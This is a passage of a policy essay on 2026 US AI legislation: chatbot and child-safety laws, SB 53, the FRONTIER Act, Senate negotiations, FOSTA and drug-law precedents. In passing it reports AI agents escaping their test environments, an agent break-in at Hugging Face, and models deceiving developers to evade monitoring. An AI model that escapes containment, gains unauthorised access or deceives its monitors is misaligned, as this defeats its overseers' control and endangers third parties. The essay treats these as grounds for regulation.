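None of the bills had enough support to advance. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "can self-regulate", and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Those statements would have been harder to make if people had died, which is about the best evidence for the sceptics in the episode.

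The break-ins were only one possible cause of the September activity. Roll Call attributes it to the industry's dire warnings about national security. Three days earlier, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) had reported that the heads of both companies were urging caution. Nobody can say how much of the alarm came from the break-ins and how much from the executives, who were partly reacting to the same events.

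### Polls, money and the November elections

An AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), appeared in October. The break-ins alone may not explain this view, because Americans were uneasy before them. In a Pew survey in June 2025, half of adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and one in ten said the reverse.

The campaigns are more informative, because candidates have to choose what to talk about. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. People can say they were affected by each of these. The firm's list does not include escaped AI systems, even though it came four months after the most dramatic escape so far.

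The New Republic reported that people who run Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had put $100 million into a super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit on elections. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the AI industry's groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the safety groups may have backed candidates who were going to win anyway.

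Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though it would still need the signature of a president who calls the danger a hoax. If a frontier AI law passes, the main reason is more likely to be the change of majority than the break-ins, as far as anyone can tell from the campaigns.

### What victims change

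A law can pass without victims. Three states have passed frontier AI laws this way, and Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens in 1996 after a man merely bought plague bacteria by mail. Having victims does help, mainly because it persuades more legislators in more states to introduce bills and makes the subject politically safe for both parties.

Victims matter most in determining which harms a law covers. Chatbot laws deal with suicide and children because families brought those cases. Even SB 53, which addresses disasters that have not happened, has a reporting rule that mostly applies once someone has been hurt. The companies that wanted that wording were not thinking about victims' families, but they got it more easily because no family had ever lost anyone to a stolen model or an escaped agent, so nobody came to the hearing to object.

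## Whether narrow laws crowd out frontier-risk law

Parents who fill a hearing room take up time and sympathy that a bill on escaped AI systems might otherwise have had. The sceptics' fifth premise is that each narrow law therefore makes a frontier law less likely. This could happen in at least four ways:

- People who worry about chatbots have less worry left for catastrophes.
- Committees have few working days, and child safety uses them up.
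- A legislator who has passed one popular AI law feels that the job is done.
- Congress protects narrow state laws and overrides broad ones in the same deal.

### Competition for the public's concern

The best experiments on this subject test the opposite claim, made by some researchers, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI threatening humanity, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome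 was and how much it would matter.

The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. The closest result to a distraction effect came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

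The sceptics' argument depends on the reverse effect, in which news of a teenager's suicide makes people care less about an engineered epidemic. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this, because one of their groups read only about present harms, but their article doesn't report how concerned that group was about catastrophes. Their data are public, so someone could check. No other study seems to have tested the reverse effect.

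Even a clear result would only partly answer the question, because reading about a harm is different from seeing a legislature deal with it. A better experiment would tell some voters that their state had just passed a chatbot law, then ask all participants whether they wanted a law on frontier models.

Committees also don't simply follow the public's worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, treats the experiments as evidence that individuals don't get distracted, but it leaves open whether regulators and legislatures do. That question matters more for whether narrow laws crowd out frontier-risk law.

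### The session that Cruz cancelled

Ted Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which has handled both chatbot bills and frontier AI bills. In May 2026 he told parents at a rally that "if we do nothing else in Washington, we need to be protecting our kids" (The Washington Times, 2026).

The committee had little time. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted 33 working days left in the year when both chambers would meet, as of July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Cruz was reportedly considering July 29 for a markup of AI bills, where the committee would amend them and vote on whether to send them to the full Senate, but he had not officially scheduled it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Cruz cancelled an AI markup planned for before the August recess because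 he wanted to focus on child safety.

The Senate Commerce Committee met on August 5, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Its agenda listed five child-safety bills and some Coast Guard promotions, but nothing on frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, describes parents holding placards with pictures of their dead children. The bills the committee approved included the CHATBOT Act, which would require a parent's consent before a child could open a chatbot account, and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect children.

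This is the closest thing to a documented case of crowding out, but later events count against it. Five weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were close to introducing a frontier bill. Cruz was one of the negotiators. The talks stalled long after the child-safety markup was over, because the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the November elections.

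Starting in July would have given the negotiators more time. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, noted in September that the House would sit for only one more week before the elections and the Senate for three. But it's hard to see why senators who couldn't agree in September, with the break-ins in the news and both parties calling for action, would have agreed in July.

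It is also unclear what the cancelled session would have done. Cruz's July agenda might have included a package from Senator Marsha Blackburn that combined the Kids Online Safety Act with an override of state AI laws. According to NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, Cruz said on July 21 that he intended to mark up the package if the override was narrow. If that package was the main business, cancelling the session may have protected the states' frontier laws.

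Narrow bills also stalled. At the end of September, Cruz blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). That same week, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*, 2026). If narrow bills were crowding out broad ones, one would expect the narrow ones to pass.

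### Whether one win satisfies a legislator

A visible win does not seem to have made legislators lose interest in frontier risk. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were the lead sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in 2025, and a year later they were negotiating the Senate's frontier bill. Josh Hawley, who wrote the GUARD Act, and Richard Blumenthal, a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, are also behind the bill on federal testing for loss of control.

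These four are unusually interested in technology, so they may be the least likely to feel that the job is done. The premise could still hold for a legislator who votes for one AI bill a year and doesn't want to consider another. Nobody seems to have measured this, but roll calls in states that voted on both kinds of bill would be a reasonable place to start.

State legislation shows no sign of crowding out either. In 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, a frontier law, and SB 243, a companion chatbot law, about two weeks apart. Three states had companion chatbot laws in force by September 2026, and two of them, California and New York, also have frontier laws. Both have large, well-staffed legislatures with Democratic majorities, which probably explains the overlap better than any effect of one law on the other.

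The sceptics' best example is California's 2026 session, which produced SB 1119 but no fix for SB 53. The late start on SB 53 would explain that as well as crowding out would.

### What happened after FOSTA

Congress made a narrow exception to a broad rule in 2018, and critics of harm-by-harm lawmaking could treat what followed as a warning. The rule, Section 230, has protected websites from lawsuits over users' posts since 1996. Backpage, a classified-ad site, used it to defeat a lawsuit by three young women whom traffickers had advertised there as children. Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which the Senate passed 97 to 2. It lets states prosecute websites, and victims sue them, over some kinds of involvement in sex trafficking.

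Congress added no further exceptions to Section 230 in the seven years after FOSTA. The best-supported attempt was the EARN IT Act, which would have opened websites to more claims over images of child sexual abuse. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act left the text of Section 230 unchanged.

Congress added no exceptions to Section 230 between 1996 and FOSTA's passage in 2018, and it has added none since. FOSTA therefore did not crowd out later exceptions, because the rate was already about zero.

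The later failures also have other explanations. Many Democrats wanted websites to remove more of what users posted, while many Republicans wanted them to remove less, so the parties could agree that Section 230 was bad without agreeing on how to change it. Opponents of the EARN IT Act could also point to FOSTA's record. Several sites had closed their personal advertisements, and sex workers said this pushed them into more dangerous ways of finding clients. By early 2021, prosecutors had used FOSTA's new crime only once.

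That last explanation is a kind of crowding out, since one narrow law made the next harder to pass. But it happened because FOSTA worked badly, and a broad law that worked badly would have had the same effect. Satisfaction among lawmakers is a poor explanation, because Blumenthal, who co-sponsored the Senate version of FOSTA, later co-sponsored the EARN IT Act.

FOSTA is also an imperfect comparison. The EARN IT Act was itself narrow, so its failure is weak evidence about whether narrow laws block broad ones. Every exception to Section 230 narrows an existing immunity that companies will fight to keep, whereas AI developers have no such immunity for an escaped model.

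### Bargains that spare children's laws

The most worrying possibility is that Congress will win votes for overriding the states' frontier laws by leaving their child-safety laws alone. Senators tried a version of this in June 2025. The Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Senator Blackburn planned an amendment to remove it. Axios (2025) reported that she dropped the amendment after Senator Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws protecting children online and people's names, images and likenesses.

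The deal soon collapsed. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said that it did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act only six weeks earlier. If passing a narrow law made senators willing to give up broader protection, it should have done so that summer. Opponents of the ban instead used the act to argue that Congress had done nothing about AI beyond sexual deepfakes.

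A smaller bargain did go through in 2026. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the White House brokered a deal that let Meta and Google send lower-ranking executives to a Senate hearing on child safety instead of their chief executives. In return, the administration backed a bill on sexual blackmail named after James Woods, a 17-year-old who had killed himself. His parents condemned the deal and said the bill was "never intended to become a political bargaining chip". The public lost some testimony, not a frontier law, but the deal shows how a narrow bill with a sympathetic name can be traded for something else.

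### The executive order of December 2025

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is an executive order against what President Trump considers excessive state regulation of AI. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order works indirectly. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with those laws would lose some federal broadband money. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules, and the president's advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws.

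The order bars that draft law from overriding "child safety protections". The exception appears only in the part of the order about legislation, so it does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from withholding money. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* warned about this. Tech Policy Press reported that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the administration would not push back on children's laws, but that promise is not part of the order.

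SB 243 is therefore only partly safe. Its rules for minors fit the exception, but its suicide-prevention protocol covers users of every age, so a lawyer could argue that the protocol is not a child-safety protection. No exception covers SB 53. The Commerce Department was to look in particular for laws that make developers disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so opponents could attack it on that ground.

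The order has done less damage than its wording suggests. New York's governor signed a frontier law that same December, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed the kind of policy statement the order had called for, and its example of a suspect state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination rather than a frontier law.

### The Great American AI Act

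Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies use AI or offer it to the public. According to a summary from Trahan's office, general laws and common-law claims would also survive, so the Raine family could go on suing OpenAI for negligence.

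That line between development and use would have overridden SB 53 and left most of SB 243 in place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that the override would most affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It suggests that rules on how companies offer chatbots would be easier to preserve, but that a law on how they test or train a model before release might not be. SB 1119, which California passed three months later, requires a risk assessment before a chatbot's release, so it could have been overridden too.

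| Proposal | SB 243 | SB 53 | What would replace the state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Probably spared where it protects children | Blocked for five years | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Partly spared in the draft law, but open to lawsuits and funding cuts | Open to lawsuits, funding cuts and an override | A "minimally burdensome" national standard, not yet written |
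| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Mostly spared | Overridden for three years | Federal safety plans, incident reports and audits |

The last column matters most, because losing SB 53 would harm public safety only if its replacement were weaker. The 2025 compromise offered no replacement, so it would have been a clear case of crowding out. The Great American AI Act would have been stronger than SB 53 in some ways. Its definition of a reportable incident did not require anyone to be hurt, the requirement that let OpenAI stay silent about Hugging Face. The Act would also have required large developers to have a licensed outside auditor examine them every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. But its definition of a reportable incident left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring.

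Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the main objection, from Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He said the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. His objection has merit because the first real incident under SB 53 exposed a mistake in its wording. If the federal wording had a similar mistake, no state could correct it for three years. I would still prefer the draft to SB 53 alone, mainly for its audits and broader definition, though Congress could have weakened it before a vote. The sponsors later introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act.

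It is harder to show that narrow laws cause such bargains. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, praised it for "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). But sponsors could promise to preserve that ability even if no state had passed a children's law yet.

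Narrow laws also give more people a reason to defend state AI laws. A campaign group against sexual exploitation has little interest in frontier models, but it objected to an order that threatens SB 53 because the order might also threaten laws protecting children. A complete exemption for children's laws would remove that reason, and frontier laws would lose some of their most sympathetic allies. This is the most plausible way for narrow laws to do the harm that sceptics predict.

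## Whether narrow laws prepare frontier-risk law

Defenders of narrow laws expect them to make a frontier law easier to pass. Legislators could reuse wording that has already survived one round of objections. An agency that hired staff to police chatbots might learn enough to police frontier models. Parents' groups and AI safety groups that met while working on one bill could campaign together for the next. Companies already used to one set of rules might oppose new ones less strongly.

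If narrow laws prepare the way for frontier-risk laws, bill texts, sponsor lists and votes should show links from one to the other. They show some links between bills, but most run from one frontier bill to another, not from a children's law to a frontier bill.

### "Duty of care" in two kinds of bill

The most promising trace of narrow laws in frontier-risk law is the phrase "duty of care." In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create such a duty for AI developers. Rozen reported that the bill would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

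The negotiators already knew the same phrase well from the Kids Online Safety Act, which had centred on it for years. The version of that bill that the Senate passed by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 would have required online platforms to take reasonable care, when designing their features, to prevent foreseeable harms to children such as eating disorders and suicidal behaviour. Thune was one of the bill's four lead sponsors when senators reintroduced it in 2025, and Cruz's committee approved it about five weeks before the frontier talks became public.

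The senators could also have found the duty of care elsewhere. California's SB 1047 had applied a duty of reasonable care to frontier developers in 2024, and both bills took the idea from negligence law, which is much older. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could compare the wording. Civil liberties groups objected to the duty in the children's bill, arguing that platforms would respond by deleting lawful posts, and House Republicans left it out of their own version in December 2025. The groups' objection has less force against a duty to contain a model, which has little to do with what people write online.

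The senators would have had to change how the duty works as well as whom it covers. Negligence law applies only after an injury, but under the Senate draft the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, says Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". That is a serious gap, since developers and their critics disagree about which steps are reasonable.

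The draft may also have been narrower than the phrase suggests. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted national laboratory scientists to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help with biological or nuclear weapons. Cantwell later published a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360. Neither senator's September description mentioned loss of control. A bill limited to those subjects would cover Scenario A, where a model helps a would-be weapon maker, but might miss Scenario B, the undirected break-in, even though reports of AI agents hacking other companies had added to the pressure on Congress.

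The talks stalled at the end of September. President Trump had already said existing powers over technology companies were adequate, which suggested he would not sign the bill anyway.

### A definition that Congress did copy

Evidence of reused wording is much clearer in the House. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revision of the frontier-model part of their June draft. The definition of catastrophic risk in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is nearly a copy of the one in SB 53, California's frontier law, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, the same item on models that evade control, and nearly the same exemptions.

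The sponsors made one useful addition to SB 53's list of weapons, "cyber weapon". Their bill's definition could therefore cover a criminal who used a model's help to attack a power grid, which California's definition probably does not cover.

California's frontier law therefore helped prepare for a federal one. New York and Illinois had already borrowed from it, and CSIS concludes that the modest state laws, which mirror what companies already do, could serve as a blueprint for Congress. But the borrowed definition came from a law on catastrophic risk, and no chatbot or deepfake law seems to have contributed to it.

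### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill has three tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and a yearly outside audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access to their records at any time. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post by the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies.

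The bill's definition of a critical safety incident fixes the main fault in SB 53. Loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights both count, even if no one is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Reports are due within 72 hours, so OpenAI might have had to report the escape its staff noticed around May 26 by the end of that month. This is uncertain because the bill does not define loss of control. The Canary Institute reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and it wants the sponsors to say so in the text.

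The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use, which no state law allows. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. But to issue an order, the secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a disaster above the thresholds. On July 7, when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after several escapes, it would have been hard to argue that more than 50 people were in danger. The secretary could therefore stop a test only if the danger were large, although the reporting rule would also cover small warning signs.

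Verifiers would assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $300 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the company refused to pay for a $1 million fix that would halve the risk, although that refusal would be negligent under Judge Hand's formula. The bill leaves much to the licensing rules, which could require verifiers to be stricter.

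The Canary Institute supports the bill but lists several weaknesses. The bill would give the new under secretary for AI security, who would receive the reports, no funding and no power to demand documents. Only the verifiers at the top tier would have to refer an imminent risk to the secretary. The bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections.

| | FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026) | Senate draft (September 2026) |
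|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a frontier model; for reports, a loss of control or access to weights, even with no injury | Developing one of the most advanced models |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and emergency orders to suspend a model | Demands for proof, government auditors and a power to block release |
| State law | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports; spares laws protecting minors | Blocks states from enforcing their own laws on certain catastrophic risks |
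| Scenario A: help with a bioweapon, no attack | Large developers must report the risk, and the secretary could suspend the model | Probably covered |
| Scenario B: undirected break-in, no injuries | Probably reportable | Unclear |
| Scenario C: many deaths, system out of control | Reportable, and families could still sue under general law | Unclear |
| Progress | In committee | Talks stalled in late September |

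LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the House bill since it went to two committees on the day it was introduced. A revised version followed in November, with provisions on near misses, deception of developers and corrective orders. If Congress does not pass the bill before January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a rival bill for emergencies, which would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Homeland Security Department could order them to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress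 could not simply pass both bills as written.

The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state law resembles the bargain that worries sceptics, because it spares children's laws and displaces California's SB 53. In return, the country would get a better reporting rule and a power to halt a model. But a company could argue in court that forced disclosure violates the First Amendment, and the Canary Institute points out that nothing in the bill ties its override of state law to the federal duties. A judge could therefore strike down the duties and leave the states unable to replace them. The sponsors could prevent this by adding one sentence that makes the override depend on the duties.

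### Who backs both kinds of law

Several members of Congress work on both child safety and frontier risk. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal, both sponsors of child-safety bills, were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill. Erin Houchin, one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, has also written a bill on chatbots and children. This overlap doesn't show that work on children led them to frontier risk. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on testing advanced models in September 2025, a month before the GUARD Act on companion chatbots.

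The advocacy groups overlap less. Encode, which sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, has also campaigned against sexual deepfakes, and is probably the best example of a group that moved from one issue to the other. Parents' groups have mostly focused on chatbots and social media. They have joined AI safety groups to oppose federal bans on state AI laws, and that alliance matters because such a ban would remove both kinds of law. But parents who don't want Congress to override a state's chatbot law may not support audits of frontier models.

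State attorneys general show the same pattern. In May 2025, 40 of them signed a letter against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that August, 44 wrote to AI companies about chatbots and children. Their October 2026 suits against OpenAI go further by covering both suicides and the attack on Hugging Face in the same complaints. An office that began investigating ChatGPT over children could add claims about the escaped agents with little extra work. This is the clearest case of narrow work leading to broader work, though it produced lawsuits rather than a frontier bill.

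Groups that changed their position on the FRONTIER Act were responding to its text. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws. After the sponsors narrowed the override, Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but still wanted some flaws fixed, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, also endorsed the revised bill.

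### Two California bills in one session

California offers a natural comparison because its legislature passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53 in the same weeks of September 2025. The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 and SB 53 by 57 to 7. It has 80 members, so at least 36 voted for both bills. The Senate passed SB 243 by 33 to 3 and SB 53 by 29 to 8, so at least 22 of its 40 members voted for both.

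California's votes on the two bills are good evidence that voting for a chatbot law does not stop a legislator from voting for a frontier law. They are weak evidence that the chatbot law prepared legislators for the frontier law, because Democrats held about three quarters of the seats in each chamber and would probably have passed either bill alone. The frontier effort also started first. SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, which the legislature had passed a year earlier, before any state had a companion chatbot law, so if either effort made the other easier, it was the frontier bill that helped the chatbot bill.

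New York also has both kinds of law, but it resembles California too closely to add much. Utah is the more interesting test. It passed a chatbot law in 2025, but a frontier bill introduced there in 2026 did not pass.

### Agencies and companies

Narrow laws could train the officials who later enforce a broad one. The closest example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children, and a year later it was demanding records about security incidents from OpenAI. Its staff must have learned something about how OpenAI keeps records and who makes decisions there, but they will have learned little about containing an agent that is trying to escape its test environment.

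Most of the specialised knowledge that frontier-risk law needs comes from outside the narrow laws. The Commerce Department's AI safety researchers work at an institute that began in 2023 under an executive order, not a chatbot law. Yearly reports under California's SB 243 go to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which makes sense for that law but doesn't help with SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Auditing skills may transfer better, since an auditor who has learned to get straight answers from an AI company could do so on several subjects. However, Illinois will require its first frontier audits from 2028, while the first audits under SB 1119, California's newer chatbot law, are due by January 2029, so the chatbot auditors may learn from the frontier auditors.

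Companies have become more willing to accept regulation, but probably not because of chatbot laws. OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 probably had more to do with its hope for a national standard and with the attack on Hugging Face, which gave it a reason to look cooperative. CSIS's finding about modest laws suggests a simpler explanation for the early victories, which is that companies can tolerate a law that mostly requires what they already do.

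### California tries again

On December 7, 2026, California senators introduced a package of AI bills that they described as a landmark. It would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight of AI systems, create safety standards and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). None of these measures depends on there being a victim. Under the state constitution, a committee normally has to wait 30 days before it can hear a new bill. Any bill that passes in 2027 will go to a new governor, because Gavin Newsom's last term ends in January.

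The package also fits the pattern of frontier laws drawing on earlier ones. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut a model down, and some of the states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to restrict self-improving models. A year of escaped agents seems to have revived these ideas.

A federal law might not block the package. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models, and a moratorium is not one of these. The Senate draft would have been a greater threat to the package because it would have blocked state laws according to the risk they address, which could cover any kind of rule on that risk. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterm results could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences among state laws.

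### A poisoned medicine and a sedative

American drug law is the best historical case for the idea that narrow harms can produce broad rules. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The drug in it treated infections, but the company had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required the company to do so.

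The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because its label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. The agency sent out its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made.

After diethylene glycol in a medicine killed people, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. It required companies to submit evidence that any new drug was safe before they sold it. The drug could then go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The act also covered cosmetics and medical devices, which had played no part in the deaths. A law aimed only at the cause of the deaths might have banned diethylene glycol in medicines.

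In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for more evidence, which prevented the 60-day review period from expiring. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it had injured thousands of babies abroad. The FDA knew of 17 injured babies in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

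Congress responded in 1962 with amendments that passed both chambers unanimously. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the effectiveness requirement was unrelated to the harm the drug had caused.

Both laws were wider than the harm because public anger won votes for a broader bill that was already in progress. Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 drug law since 1933, and after the 1937 deaths legislators added the rule on new drugs to their unfinished bill. The 1962 bill came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent more than two years investigating drug prices. Legislators dropped his patent proposals but kept the requirement to prove effectiveness.

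The broad law also drew on an agency's long experience with a weak one. The government had spent decades inspecting factories and losing cases under the 1906 act, which dealt mainly with adulterated products and false labels. In 1933 FDA officials put together an exhibition of dangerous products that they had no power to remove, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Here a narrow law did prepare a broad one, partly because enforcing it revealed its gaps. But the process was slow. Congress had required licences for makers of vaccines and serums in 1902, after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis, yet makers of ordinary medicines faced no comparable rule until 1938.

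The FRONTIER Act was already in draft seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and its sponsors used the news when they introduced it. A release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office called the disclosed incident "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But AI does not yet have an agency like the old FDA. The Commerce Department's researchers can study a model but can't keep it off the market, and nobody in Washington can delay an AI product by asking for more evidence, as Kelsey could with a drug. California's Office of Emergency Services comes closest because it administers a frontier law, though that law is weak and its first year has exposed a specific fault. The FTC and the state attorneys general have sued AI companies, but mostly over what happened after a product went on sale.

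The history is less reassuring about timing. Drug regulators could learn from a disaster because it was limited, and inspectors could collect most of the remaining bottles. Nobody could collect an engineered virus, or every copy of a model that had spread itself across the internet. The thalidomide case is more hopeful because Congress acted on what had nearly happened at home, even though most of the victims were in other countries. The president signed the 1938 act about eight months after the first reports of deaths. Congress would match that pace if it enacted a frontier law by late March 2027, after the new members arrive and the sponsors reintroduce their bill.
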